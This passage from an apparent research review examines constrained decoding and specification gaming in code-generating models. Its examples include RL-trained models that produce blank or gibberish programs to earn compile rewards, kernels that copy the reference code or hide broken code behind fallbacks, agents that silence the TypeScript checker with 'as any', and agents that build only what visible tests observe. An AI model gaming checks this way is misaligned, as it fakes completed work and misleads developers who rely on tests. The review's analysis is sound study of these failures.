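Park and colleagues demonstrated the distortion with a real model. They asked Mixtral, an open-weight model, for a binary string ending in 1, and it complied about 90% of the time. Then they masked its output with the grammar from the introduction, which allows 00000 and any five-digit string that starts with 1. The share of strings ending in 1 fell to 30%, because the model often started with 0 and the grammar then forced it to write 00000. The pass rate could fall below the unconstrained one because the grammar also rejects most strings that satisfy the request, such as 01 and 101.

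Their correction, called ASAp, learns from earlier samples. It draws the first sample as masking would. If that sample is 00000, ASAp works back through the string and records how little probability the model gave to ending it this way. This lowers the weight of an initial 0 in the next sample. With enough samples, the output converges on the distribution that filtering would give. However, *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that ASAp can need thousands of samples to start converging.

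*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) avoids this wait. Its method, CARS, lets the model write freely at first and discards invalid outputs, as filtering does. It also records every invalid token the model could have chosen along the way and rules those tokens out in later attempts. This removes only invalid text, so the samples match exact filtering from the start.

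Their experiment on database queries compares masking with filtering, keeping the model, questions and grammar the same to isolate distortion. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1,034 questions by writing SQL queries, and the researchers checked whether each query returned the right result.

| Method | Right result | Samples per question |
|---|---|---|
| masking | 52.5% | 1.00 |
| filtering | 57.6% | 2.06 |
| CARS | 57.8% | 1.11 |

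Every query satisfied the grammar, so the five-point difference consists of about 50 valid but wrong queries, out of 1,034, that masking caused. When the model wrote chemical formulas for three classes of molecule, all the outputs again satisfied the grammar, but chemistry software could interpret 87% of those from CARS and only 70% of those from masking.

CARS works less well when the model rarely writes anything valid, or when mistakes only become visible late. In one test with a demanding SQL grammar, it couldn't get 100 valid samples from the Qwen models in 2,000 attempts. Parys and colleagues expect type systems to suit the method, but some type errors show up late, such as changing a variable declared constant many lines earlier.

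CARS doesn't need a perfect check on unfinished programs, which is an advantage for typed code. It can skip the check wherever the answer is unclear and still sample exactly, as long as something can check the finished program. An ordinary compiler could do that, so CARS wouldn't have to block a call to a function defined later.

Another approach is to learn the correction in advance. Özgü and colleagues used 1,000 unconstrained samples per grammar to train a small model to predict, from the state of the parser, whether a text would end up valid. On 12 of 14 small grammars, a simple version followed the model's own distribution at least as closely as masking did. It took 2.5 seconds per sample, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for ASAp. The researchers measured closeness and speed, so these results don't show whether the outputs were correct more often.

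*GrammarRL* trains the language model to write well under a grammar. Its reward combines two probabilities from a frozen reference model, the probability of the output given the input and the probability of the input given the output. Each one alone favours a different kind of degenerate output. Combining them improved results by 9.8 points on average over masking that always picks the most probable allowed token. But because this method adds a reward, it can bring back the risk of gaming even as it corrects a bias in decoding.

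### Valid JSON with the wrong contents

Developers use masking most often for JSON, a text format that stores data in named fields. A JSON schema lists the fields and their types, much as a function's signature lists the types of its inputs and output. Many more people have tested masking with schemas than with typed code, and their results bear on whether forcing a format also makes the content worse.

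Models may reason less well when they have to fit their answer into a format. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) gave six open-weight models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and asked for answers either in free text or in one of four formats, including JSON. Each model's average accuracy fell when it had to use a format. Most of the loss came from the request itself, which lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, while masking invalid tokens lowered it by a further 1.6. Letting the model answer freely first and convert the answer afterwards recovered most of the loss.

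Three of the four commercial models tested lost no accuracy when they were only asked to use a format, and gained one to three points on average. Enforcing the format could still badly hurt one of them, GPT-5.4 nano. Enforcing JSON changed its accuracy by between −2 and +4 points, but enforcing XML, another data format, lowered its accuracy in mathematics by 59 points.

*The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that schemas hurt models with fewer than three billion parameters most, because these models may need space to write out partial steps. It warns of "wrong answer, valid schema", where the output fits the required format but is incorrect. The size effect is plausible, but size predicted the losses poorly in the results of Lee and colleagues. With masking on, SmolLM3, which has three billion parameters, lost 4.8 points on average, while Qwen3 32B lost 8.0.

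Nguyen and colleagues find that masking helps when the prompt and the expected format stay the same. In one task, a model had to join the last letters of four names. A second model then extracted the answer from the first one's reasoning, either freely or constrained to output exactly four letters. The constraint raised accuracy by 3 to 6 points for each of six models. This constraint works like a refinement type, because it rules out some wrong answers as well as badly formatted ones.

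Masking helps here and slightly hurts in the other experiment, probably in part because the two experiments score outputs differently. Nguyen and colleagues count a correct answer as wrong if it isn't in the required format, so masking raises measured accuracy by fixing the format. When Lee and colleagues can't parse an output, they look for the answer in the text, so some outputs that break the format count as correct. A mask that blocks those outputs can lower accuracy without contradicting the proof.

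Constraining the reasoning itself is riskier. Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step". This usually helped, but it lowered Qwen3.5 4B's accuracy on competition mathematics by 6.6%.

The other worry is that output can fit the schema and still contain wrong values. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 models on extracting information from articles, scanned documents and meeting transcripts. GPT-5.4 followed the schema 99.3% of the time, but only 79.8% of its values were exactly right, and only 46.9% of its records were right in every field. The scoring was strict, so "United States" counted as wrong where the reference had "American". These figures show how common wrong values are in valid JSON, but not whether enforcing the schema caused them, and many are surely ordinary mistakes.

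*ExtractBench* (2026) gives more direct evidence. It repeated 210 extractions using OpenAI's, Google's and Anthropic's schema-enforcement modes and found that accuracy can fall even when the output is valid. It suggests that a model having trouble with an extraction can normally skip a field or write `null`, JSON's marker for no value, and that enforcement removes this option.

Suppose a schema requires a due date and the invoice doesn't have one. Without enforcement, the model can leave the field out, which breaks the schema but accurately reflects the invoice, whereas enforcement makes it write some date, much as a model had to write `return 1` to finish a TypeScript function. The proof that masking does no harm doesn't apply, because the schema excludes the right answer. Researchers could measure the effect by running the same extractions with a second schema that allows `null` in every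 field, and counting the values that appear only when the field is required.

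## Training experiments: rewarding code for compiling

Unlike masking and filtering, training on a checker's verdict changes the model's weights. Programs that satisfy the checker and do nothing else can therefore become more common because they score well. If type constraints encourage specification gaming, the effect should appear in these experiments.

Most of the experiments below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which works like this:

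1. The model writes a group of programs for the same task.
2. A compiler or type checker examines each one, and the software turns the verdict into a number, such as 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure.
3. The software subtracts the group's average from each number and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result is the program's advantage.
4. It adjusts the weights so that the tokens of programs with a positive advantage become more likely, and those of programs with a negative advantage less likely.

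Suppose six of eight sorting functions type-check. The average reward is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each well-typed function has an advantage of 0.58 and each ill-typed one has an advantage of −1.73. A correct sort and `return []` get the same advantage if both type-check. If all eight functions type-check, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task, however bad the functions are.

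Rewarding code for compiling, with a KL penalty, doesn't change the relative proportions of the programs that compile if training reaches the exact optimum. Real runs stop short of the optimum and sometimes omit the penalty, so we have to look at what they produce.

### Blank programs

In *Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback* (2022), Wang, Wang and colleagues trained CodeGPT, a small model, to write Python that compiles. The reward was 1 if the program compiled and −1 if it didn't. Python's compiler checks syntax but not types, and it accepts a string of spaces and line breaks as a valid program. In one of the two tasks, the model had to finish a function. If the part it received already compiled, it could earn the reward by adding only whitespace. Wang and colleagues warn that reinforcement learning is good at exploiting this loophole.

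They changed the reward to

*r* − *β* log(*π*/*ρ*),

where *r* is the original reward, *π* is the probability that the model in training gives the output, and *ρ* is the probability that the model gave it before this training. Averaged over outputs, the second term is the KL penalty. Suppose *β* is 0.1, and training has raised the probability of a blank output from one in a billion to one half. The logarithm is then about 20 and the penalty about 2, so the blank output nets −1, no better than a program that doesn't compile.

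The penalty only protects against outputs that were already rare. Wang and colleagues also set a minimum length and counted whitespace as a bad result, but neither rule excludes comments, which compile just as easily.

When the model had to write the last 25 tokens of a function, reinforcement learning alone raised the share of programs that compiled from 47% to 76%. The full method reached 94%, partly because it also trained a classifier to pick the candidate most likely to compile. Similarity to the original code, measured by the number of character edits needed to match it, stayed at about 64.5 out of 100. Widespread use of blanks or comments should have lowered similarity, so the changes probably worked. But although twice as many programs compiled, the average program came no closer to what a person had written. Wang and colleagues ran no unit tests, and they note that compiling doesn't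 guarantee correctness.

### Web apps that render a blank page

Four years later, a more elaborate reward produced a similar result. In *BoT-GRPO*, Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-3B, an open-weight model with three billion parameters, to write small web apps in React, a JavaScript library for user interfaces. Each prompt described an app, such as a crop rotation planner. The software translated the code, then opened it in a browser and took a screenshot. An error at either stage counted as a failure to compile, but a blank page did not.

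In one run, the reward came only from the compiler and a linter, a tool that flags suspicious code. The compiler imposed a large penalty if the code failed to compile, and the linter imposed smaller ones for each error and warning. Neither could add points, so adding a line could lower the model's score but never raise it.

The share of apps that compiled rose to about 74%, while their visual quality, as judged by another model, stagnated. This pattern is the sign of gaming described in the introduction. Yang and colleagues also read the code. In the example they print, the crop planner has a heading and two labelled input boxes, followed by unclosed strings and a run of meaningless words, and it rendered as a blank page.

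A type checker would probably have rejected this example. Babel, the tool that translated the apps, doesn't check types, and the pipeline seems to have been lenient about syntax too, since a strict parser shouldn't accept strings that never close. Fixing the syntax check would have removed the gibberish, but the model could still have passed with a blank page, because a React component that returns an empty box is well-typed.

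Yang and colleagues removed the degenerate solution by adding a judge to the reward. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, read the code and scored it from 0 to 10 on whether it would run, do what the prompt asked and look good. Visual quality then improved along with compilation. Runs with the full set of rewards, which also included a judge that looked at screenshots, reached compile rates of 88% to 94%, so rewarding compilation alone didn't give the best compile rate. The exact gap means little because each configuration was run only once, but a model that has started producing gibberish may well make more syntax errors, such as unclosed brackets.

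The model could in turn have learned to raise the judge's scores without writing better apps. Yang and colleagues took some precautions against this. The code judge gave a negative score to anything that wasn't React, since a model might otherwise switch to plain HTML. For evaluation they used a different model, Claude Opus 4.6, which compared pairs of screenshots without seeing the code. It rated apps from their training method above apps from ordinary GRPO in 62% to 90% of comparisons, depending on the stage of training.

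This makes crude gaming of the judge unlikely, since a blank page would lose, but it is weak evidence against subtler kinds. Both judges come from the same company and may share tastes. A screenshot also can't show whether the buttons work, so a good-looking page whose buttons do nothing could win every comparison. A person or a program would have to click through the apps to check.

A judge can also harm training when the model isn't gaming it. When Yang and colleagues let the screenshot judge assign blame to individual lines of code at full weight, the compile rate fell 24 percentage points from its peak. Cutting the weight to a fifth reduced the fall to 11 points. Having the judge finalize its score before it saw the code reduced the fall to 2 points.

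### Rewarding TypeScript for type-checking

Biagiola and colleagues ran the cleanest test of a type reward. They trained Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5 32B with GRPO, giving a program 1 if it passed the TypeScript constrainer's type checker and 0 otherwise, with no reward for passing tests. They trained each model on the problems where fewer than a tenth of its programs had passed the checker before training, about a quarter of each benchmark, and then evaluated it on the whole benchmark. The gains in type-checking therefore come partly from problems the models were trained on.

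The table shows percentages before and after training. "Free" means unconstrained decoding, and "masked" means type-constrained decoding. The last column comes from subtracting the published rates.

| Model, benchmark, decoding | Compiles | Correct | Compiles but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, HumanEval, free | 91.8 → 97.9 | 35.7 → 32.8 | 56.1 → 65.1 |
| Gemma, HumanEval, masked | 90.7 → 99.0 | 32.0 → 32.1 | 58.7 → 66.9 |
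| Gemma, MBPP, free | 87.1 → 95.1 | 50.4 → 48.5 | 36.7 → 46.6 |
| Gemma, MBPP, masked | 86.0 → 95.1 | 44.9 → 46.6 | 41.1 → 48.5 |
| Qwen, HumanEval, free | 98.1 → 98.6 | 82.3 → 82.0 | 15.8 → 16.6 |
| Qwen, HumanEval, masked | 90.9 → 96.2 | 72.3 → 77.6 | 18.6 → 18.6 |
| Qwen, MBPP, free | 96.4 → 98.0 | 79.5 → 80.1 | 16.9 → 17.9 |
| Qwen, MBPP, masked | 87.5 → 96.0 | 70.1 → 76.3 | 17.4 → 19.7 |

When Gemma wrote freely on HumanEval, six percentage points more of its programs compiled, but three points fewer were correct. (The fall in correctness is 3.7 points in the paper's text but 2.9 in its table.) Total failures rose, which is a worse result than filtering with a perfect type checker could produce. Qwen's results barely changed when it wrote freely.

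Biagiola and colleagues attribute Gemma's loss to a reward that favours well-typed but wrong programs, like the palindrome counter that called `isNaN`. That can't be the whole explanation, because the reward gives correct and incorrect programs the same score if they pass the type checker. With their KL penalty (*β* = 0.04), the optimal policy would multiply the odds of a passing program over a failing one by exp(25), or about 70 billion. For a single problem, this is practically the same as discarding every program that fails, which lowers the share of correct programs only if the checker rejects correct ones.

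This checker rejects some correct programs because it is the constrainer's own and has the same gaps. On HumanEval, training raised the share of freely written programs that passed it from 72% to 92%, but the share that the real TypeScript compiler accepted rose by only 6 points for Gemma and half a point for Qwen. Most of what training eliminated was therefore valid TypeScript. The checker would have given a reward of 0 to the correct palindrome counter, which called its helper before defining it, and 1 to the broken one.

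The most likely cause of Gemma's drop in correctness is therefore the checker's incompleteness, which also hurt decoding and is now built into the reward. Qwen was trained with the same reward, but a stronger model can more easily define the helper first and still solve the problem. Repeating the training with the ordinary compiler as the judge would test this explanation. If Gemma's correctness then held steady, that would suggest the checker's gaps caused the drop. If it still fell, that would suggest the training itself did. The drop could also be due to chance, since the published significance tests compare free with masked decoding, not the models before and after training.

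A simpler explanation for the masked results is that training reduced how often the constrainer interrupted Qwen. Biagiola and colleagues say that training made Qwen hit the time and token limits and crash the constrainer less often. On HumanEval, the share of masked programs that compiled and the share that were correct both rose by 5.3 points, while the share that compiled but failed their tests didn't change. That is what we would expect if Qwen could already solve these problems and the constrainer had been interrupting it. Even so, masked decoding remained 4.4 points behind free decoding. Gemma gained 8.3 points in compilation but almost nothing in correctness, so nearly all of the additional programs that compiled were wrong.

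Qwen almost certainly did not learn to write trivial functions on any significant scale, because it solves four-fifths of the benchmark and a switch to returning constants would have noticeably lowered its pass rate. Gemma is harder to judge. If its whole loss on HumanEval came from the 37 problems it trained on, its correctness on those problems fell by about 12 points. A model that solved few of them to begin with could have started returning constants without changing the average much, so the pass rates can't distinguish trivial functions from genuine attempts that failed.

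### GPU kernels and the reference solution

In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) trained models to write kernels, which are programs that run on a graphics processor. Each task supplied working code in PyTorch, a machine-learning library, and asked for a faster version in CUDA, Nvidia's language for its processors. The final reward was 0 for an incorrect kernel and 0.3 plus its speed as a multiple of the original's for a correct one, so a correct kernel that ran as fast as the original earned 1.3.

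They first tried giving some reward to kernels that compiled or ran without errors. The idea was appealing because many failed kernels needed only one small fix to work but received no reward. They dropped it after the model overoptimized for those steps and produced kernels that only compiled.

They instead let the model revise each kernel over several turns, and credited each attempt with its own score plus the scores of later attempts, multiplied by 0.4 for each turn of delay. An incorrect attempt therefore earns credit only if a correct one follows. If a first draft doesn't compile but the next one is correct and earns 1.3, the first draft gets 0.4 × 1.3 = 0.52. If the first draft compiles but is incorrect, and no correct kernel follows, it gets 0.

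Requiring correct output didn't stop the gaming, because the answer was in the prompt. Baronio and colleagues found several shortcuts:

- The model copied the PyTorch code, which is correct and runs at exactly the original speed.
- It wrote a broken CUDA kernel inside a `try` block, with the PyTorch code as the fallback if the kernel failed.
- It declared a class that inherited everything from the original and contained only the word `pass`, Python's statement for doing nothing.
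- It rewrote the easy operations in CUDA and left the expensive one, such as a convolution, in PyTorch.

A type checker would have no objection to any of these, since the original code obviously returns the right type.

Shortcuts of this kind were frequent with a 7-billion-parameter model, which then failed to learn the task. Baronio and colleagues attribute this to the way GRPO scales rewards. If only one kernel out of 16 receives a reward, its advantage is about 3.9, compared with 1 if half of them receive the same reward. When a model can't write a correct kernel, the copy is often the only one rewarded, so it gets the larger advantage. They switched to QwQ-32B, a stronger model that more often produced legitimate solutions to reinforce. It also found shortcuts, although less crude ones.

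They then added static checks on the text of the code. A kernel got 0 if it used PyTorch's ready-made operations, or if it contained `try`, `except` or `pass`. These rules work like a small type system written after the fact, with the known hacks in mind. By the odds relation, they should help a great deal, because nearly every known hack breaks them and few honest kernels need to. (They may reject some honest code. If the last rule is a plain text search, a comment about the "forward pass" of a neural network would trigger it.)

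Another loophole was in the test software, where types and text rules could not prevent it. The software ran the original code first, so the new kernel could receive the same memory for its output, with the right answer still in it. A kernel that computed only part of the result would then pass. Baronio and colleagues fixed this by running the new kernel first.

Given 16 independent tries of eight turns each, the model produced a correct kernel for 82% of 100 new tasks after training with these protections, up from 56% before. The share of single tries that succeeded rose from 11% to 46%. The evaluation applied the same checks as the training, so the listed shortcuts don't inflate these figures, but an unlisted one could. Baronio and colleagues don't report how often the model hacked the reward before or after they added the checks. They show that the known shortcuts no longer earned reward,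 but not that the model stopped exploiting others. They also trained without a KL penalty, which would have discouraged the model from drifting away from its original behavior.

### Adding tests to the compiler's verdict

Tests catch `return []` and blank pages, so an obvious remedy is to reward both compiling and passing tests. *A Study of Reinforcement Learning Reward for Code Generation* (Ouyang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) compared the two rewards separately and together on Python problems. Two of the four models were ordinary language models, and the other two were diffusion models, which start from a row of masked tokens and fill them in over several passes instead of writing from left to right.

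The table shows the percentage of HumanEval problems that one model of each type solved after training with different combinations of rewards. "Format" rewards output from which the software can extract code, "syntax" rewards code that parses, and "static checks" reward code that passes an analysis done without running it.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Coder 7B | DiffuCoder 7B |
|---|---|---|
| no training | 88.4 | 65.2 |
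| syntax | 89.6 | 49.4 |
| static checks | 85.4 | 67.7 |
| tests | 91.5 | 59.1 |
| format, tests | 86.6 | 47.6 |
| format, tests, syntax | 88.4 | 48.8 |
| format, tests, syntax, static checks | 87.2 | 57.3 |

Rewarding syntax alone did no visible harm to Qwen2.5-Coder and produced no degenerate solution for tests to remove. It probably had little effect of any kind, because a model that already writes valid Python gets the same reward every time, which leaves GRPO nothing to reinforce. Adding the syntax reward to the format and test rewards gained three problems out of 164, which could easily be luck.

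DiffuCoder solved about 26 fewer problems when it was rewarded only for syntax, and Ouyang and colleagues suggest that it may have gamed this narrow signal. Adding rewards for format and passing tests didn't improve its score. But it also did badly when rewarded for format and tests without syntax, so the model may simply be fragile under this kind of training. Introducing the same three rewards one at a time, each after the model had mastered the previous one, raised the score from 48.8% to 61.6%. Gaming remains a guess until someone examines the failed programs, because the study's main results are pass rates.

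How a reward combines the signals matters as much as which signals it includes. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, finds that fixed weighted sums are common. It advises against any sum in which a secondary signal can make up for failed tests, and recommends giving the secondary reward only when the tests pass.

In the theory section's example, adding a bonus of 0.05 for type-checking gave `return []` a higher expected reward than a real attempt that is correct 2% of the time. If the program gets the bonus only when it also passes the tests, the expected reward is 0.02 × 1.05 = 0.021 for the real attempt and zero for `return []`.

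Making the compile bonus depend on the tests removes the incentive to write trivial code. But the bonus was attractive because it gave the model something to learn from before it could solve the task, and it no longer does that. The change also doesn't stop the model from cheating on the tests. The copied PyTorch code compiled and gave the right output, so it would have earned every bonus.

A graded signal might keep some of the early guidance. *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (Zhang, 2025) proposes rewarding a coding agent after each step for the change in the number of errors, on top of a reward for the task. In one example, each error is worth 0.5, so removing three earns 1.5. An agent can't gain reward by adding errors and then fixing them, because it loses 0.5 for each one it adds.

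The design follows a 1999 theorem by Andrew Ng and colleagues, under which rewards of this form don't change which behaviour is best. For a task that ends, however, the theorem holds only if the final state counts the same however the agent got there. Without discounting, the step rewards add up to 0.5 times the drop in errors from start to finish. Unless the designer cancels that total at the last step, it is a bonus for finishing with fewer errors. An agent that deletes a function containing three errors then gets the same 1.5 as an agent that repairs it, and only the task reward distinguishes them.

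## Observation of coding agents working in typed languages

In the decoding and training experiments, researchers decided how strictly a model's code was type-checked. A coding agent in an ordinary software project has more freedom, because most practical typed languages let programmers turn off checking for a single value or line. An agent can use these features, called escape hatches, to suppress a type error without fixing it.

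### How to turn the checker off

One attempt at the sorting function in the introduction returned text where the signature requires a list of numbers, so TypeScript rejected it. Here is the same code with three different ways of bypassing the type checker.

```ts
return xs.sort((a, b) => a - b).join(", ") as any;

return xs.sort((a, b) => a - b).join(", ") as unknown as number[];

// @ts-expect-error
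return xs.sort((a, b) => a - b).join(", ");
```

The first version gives the result the type `any`, which TypeScript accepts where another type is required. The second uses a cast, which makes the compiler treat a value as having a given type. TypeScript doesn't allow a direct cast from text to a list, so the code casts to `unknown` first. The third uses a suppression comment, which hides any error on the next line. All three versions compile but still return text.

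Python similarly doesn't enforce type hints when a program runs, but a separate checker such as mypy can read them and report errors. The comment `# type: ignore` hides the errors on its line.

Rust is stricter, because its `unsafe` keyword allows a few extra operations, such as following a raw memory address, but leaves ordinary type checking on. The placeholder `todo!()` is closer to the TypeScript examples, because it satisfies the type checker anywhere, as `panic!()` does. But a test that reaches `todo!()` fails at once, whereas the TypeScript program keeps running with a value of the wrong type. Languages for formally verified code also have ways around their checks, such as assumptions that the verifier accepts without proof.

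Escape hatches such as `as any` bypass the type checker. An agent asked to write a sorting function can also satisfy the checker with `return []`, which obeys every type rule but doesn't sort anything. A project can find `as any` with a text search and ban it, but catching `return []` takes a reviewer who knows what the function should do or a test that checks it. Banning escape hatches could make things worse when an agent can't do the task, because it may write something like `return []` instead, whereas `as any` at least marks where the types don't fit.

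### Nine times as many uses of `any`

In *Mining Type Constructs Using Patterns in AI-Generated Code*, Lee, Ul Hassan and Hindle (2026) counted escape hatches in pull requests, which are proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. They expected agents to exploit the type system instead of solving the underlying problems. Their source was a public dataset of 33,596 TypeScript pull requests from agents and 5,080 from humans. They used a text-pattern search and then GPT-4o to select the ones that changed types, which left 545 from five agents and 269 from humans.

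Agents' pull requests added an average of 2.16 uses of `any`, nine times the average of 0.24 for humans. Agents also used more kinds of type features per pull request, including safe ones (5.5 to 6.7, depending on the agent, compared with 2.7 for humans). We would expect both results if agents' pull requests contained more TypeScript. Without a count per line of code, it isn't clear how much of the ninefold difference would remain.

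The number of `any`s added also varied widely between pull requests. Lee and colleagues report an effect size of 0.32 (the difference between the averages divided by the standard deviation), so the standard deviation must be about 6, nearly three times the agents' average. A minority of pull requests probably added most of the `any`s.

What an added `any` means for safety also depends on the task. Someone adding types to old JavaScript may use `any` as a first step, which leaves the code no less safe than before. Other pull requests are meant to replace `any` with something more specific. Cursor's agent added 2.46 uses of `any` for every one it removed, and OpenAI's Codex added 2.34, but GitHub Copilot removed more than it added.

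Lee and colleagues conclude that agents prioritize getting code to compile over keeping its types sound. That is plausible, but a finished pull request can't show it. We would need to see an agent write a specific type, get an error, and then switch to `any`, a sequence that session logs would record.

The other main result is that maintainers accepted the agents' pull requests 1.8 times as often. The last two rows of this table come from the published rates.

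| | Agents (545) | Humans (269) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 45.8% | 25.3% |
| Rejected | 42.6% | 2.6% |
| No decision | 11.6% | 72.1% |
| Accepted, as a share of those decided | 52% | 91% |

Maintainers also rejected the agents' pull requests far more often. Most of the human pull requests had no decision, but among those that were decided, the acceptance rate was much higher for humans than for agents. So the figures don't show that reviewers prefer the agents' code or overlook its use of `any`.

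The two groups also differ in ways unrelated to types. A developer who uses an agent on their own project can accept the change immediately, while a volunteer on someone else's project may wait months. *Why Agentic-PRs Get Rejected* (2026) lists seven reasons for rejection that appeared only among agents' pull requests. One is that somebody opened the pull request just to try out an agent and never meant to merge it.

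The agents' acceptance rates ranged from 33% for Copilot to 60% for Codex. Copilot was also the only agent that removed more `any`s than it added. This is weak evidence that reviewers punish careful typing, because there are only five agents and they probably did different work in different projects.

### When type-checking was the score

Before coding agents existed, researchers noticed that `any` could inflate a score. They had trained models to add type annotations to JavaScript, and usually scored them by how often a predicted annotation exactly matched the human-written one. In *Do Machine Learning Models Produce TypeScript Types That Type Check?*, Yee and Guha (2023) argued that models should instead be scored on whether the resulting code type-checks, since one wrong annotation can stop a whole package from compiling.

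Researchers used three models to add type annotations to 513 popular JavaScript packages. Only 9% to 21% of the packages then type-checked, depending on the model, so they also counted the individual files that did. In those error-free files, they counted how many annotations were trivial, meaning `any`, a list of `any`, or `Function`, which accepts every function.

| Model | Files without errors | Trivial annotations in those files | Annotations that match a human's |
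|---|---|---|---|
| InCoder | 69% | about 40% | 27% |
| DeepTyper | 43% | about 60% | 32% |
| LambdaNet | 25% | about 25% | 42% |

The two scores rank the models in opposite orders. LambdaNet matched human annotations most often but produced the fewest files that type-checked, partly because a specific type can conflict with the rest of the code, while `any` almost never does. Trivial annotations like `any` don't explain the whole difference, since DeepTyper used more of them than InCoder, yet fewer of its files type-checked. InCoder annotated only function inputs, which gave it fewer chances to be wrong, and some of its lead comes from a single package with over 400 files.

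None of these models were trained on the type checker's results, so they weren't gaming it. If they had been, using `any` everywhere would have been an easy way to raise their scores. Yee and Guha acknowledge this weakness and present their measure as an improvement, not a definitive one.

Some code that type-checked also contained wrong annotations. In a package that reformats names, LambdaNet annotated a separator as a number, although the rest of the package passes in text. The checker didn't report the mismatch because LambdaNet had also given the enclosing function the type `Function`, which stops the checker from comparing arguments with parameter types.

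In another example, a package exports a function that takes another function as its input and throws an error if given anything else. LambdaNet annotated the input as text, without using an escape hatch. TypeScript accepts this annotation and infers that the branch for functions will never run, but anyone who passes in text, as the annotation specifies, will get an error.

### Suppressing errors openly

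An escape hatch from type checking can also be the right choice. *AgenticTyper* (Pohle, 2026) used agents based on Claude Sonnet 4.5 to add types to two old JavaScript codebases totaling 81,000 lines. When the agents turned on type checking, it reported 633 errors. Some came from real bugs, and others came from working code that TypeScript can't describe, such as code that relies on JavaScript converting text to numbers automatically.

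The agents had to fix the annotations without changing what the programs did. If they couldn't, they were allowed to add a suppression comment. They marked suspected bugs for a human to review and gave a neutral explanation for code that worked.

After every edit, the software compiled the new version to plain JavaScript, compared it with the original, and warned the agent if anything other than the types had changed. This catches an agent that gets rid of an error by deleting code. The method only works when there is existing code with the right behaviour to compare against, which an agent writing a new feature doesn't have.

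The checker reported no errors after 20 minutes and $25 of computing. The same job had taken an experienced developer a full working day. But the agents left 409 suppression comments, so they hid many of the 633 errors instead of fixing them. Pohle classifies 383 of the comments as necessary and 26 as avoidable. In some of the avoidable cases, the agent suppressed the same bug in several places when it could have dealt with the bug once at the source.

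An agent that suppressed every error without looking would also have reached zero errors. It would differ in its labels and its number of avoidable suppressions, which the type checker doesn't measure. This is a reason not to treat every use of an escape hatch as gaming, and not to use the number of remaining errors as a score.

### A database of separate parts

Programs that use no escape hatches can still miss the task entirely, as the Codex agent's C compiler did by relying on a lookup table. The more common kind of failure occurred in another SpecBench task, a database.

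The task was to build a database in C that answers SQL queries. A query can use JOIN to combine two tables, GROUP BY to sort the results into groups, and HAVING to filter those groups. The visible tests covered each feature separately. One agent wrote separate code for each feature and passed all of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones. When a query joined two tables and grouped the results by a column from the second table, the grouping code couldn't find that column.

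Zhao and colleagues count this as reward hacking, but they don't think the agent did it deliberately. Although a compiler can check that two parts of a program agree about a data structure they share, these parts shared too little for it to check. If the agent had first defined one type for columns and used it in every feature, a type checker could have caught some of the mismatches, but C doesn't require a shared type.

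Adding visible tests that combined features reduced the gap between visible and hidden test scores for the database from 35 percentage points to 9. But the same change increased the gap for the C compiler by 25 points.

### A well-typed compiler that accepts ill-typed programs

SpecBench also includes a test of a different C compiler, which Claude Opus 4.6 wrote in Rust under human supervision. All 186,000 lines of it had to pass Rust's type checker. The compiler had already passed the GCC torture suite, a set of more than 900 C programs that developers use to test compilers.

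On SpecBench, this compiler passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the hidden ones. Nearly all of the difference came from tests in which the compiler should reject a faulty program. Although its own code had satisfied a strict type checker, the compiler missed type errors in the programs it was given. It accepted a call that passed three inputs to a function that takes two, and `float x = "hello"`, which stores text in a variable for numbers.

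Rust's type checker could not detect that the compiler accepted invalid C programs, because a function that accepts every C program has the same type as one that accepts only valid programs. The torture suite didn't catch the problem either, because it tests only valid programs. Zhao and colleagues treat this failure as a form of reward hacking, but it might as easily be residual error, since a developer who never sees a test with an invalid program can forget to handle one. The compiler handled valid programs well, passing over 97% of the hidden tests that combined features.

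### A library that nothing uses

In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) gave agents a working React data table and asked them to rebuild it as a reusable library for Angular, a web framework based on TypeScript. They used GitHub Copilot's command-line agent with two models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. The table's behaviour was checked in a browser by 222 tests. Since a library can't run by itself, the tests ran on a demo app that was supposed to use it.

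Each model did the task nine times. In three runs, it had no access to the tests. In three more, it could run the tests, but the instructions warned it to treat them as an aid, not as the goal. In the last three, it could run the tests and got no such warning. The agents never saw the tests' code, only their names and whether they passed.

The runs without tests all produced real but incomplete libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. With tests available, 11 of the 12 runs passed at least 221. (The exception was a GPT-5.5 run that never used the tests and passed 161.)

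Ma and colleagues then checked whether the demo apps used the libraries. They looked at four table features in each of the 12 runs, or 48 cases in total: row selection, sorting, column resizing and keyboard navigation. In 12 cases, the library contained the feature but the demo ignored it and used its own copy. In 8 more, the library didn't contain a working version. These cases came from seven runs, five by GPT-5.5 and two by Claude. One GPT-5.5 run put everything in a single 1,758-line file and had no library.

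To confirm this, the researchers replaced library functions with ones that do nothing. In a GPT-5.5 run where the demo did not use the library's code for resizing columns, all 29 resizing tests still passed. In a Claude run where the demo used the library, 12 of the 29 failed.

A type checker can accept all of this, because unused code and a second copy of it can both be well-typed. A tool that tracks dependencies between parts of a project would help more, although an agent could satisfy it by importing the library and ignoring the result.

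Ma and colleagues distinguish this from reward hacking because the tests were fair and a proper library would have passed them. It still counts as specification gaming under the two-part definition in the introduction, because the instructions asked for a reusable library and the programs scored almost perfectly without one. In one run, GPT-5.5 explicitly planned to "implement only the behavior the harness can observe".

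The comparison with the runs that had no tests is weaker than it looks, because no demo was built in those runs and there was nowhere else to put the features. Claude bypassed the library in two of the three runs without the warning and in none of the three with it. The warning seems to have helped, but three runs of each kind are too few to be sure.

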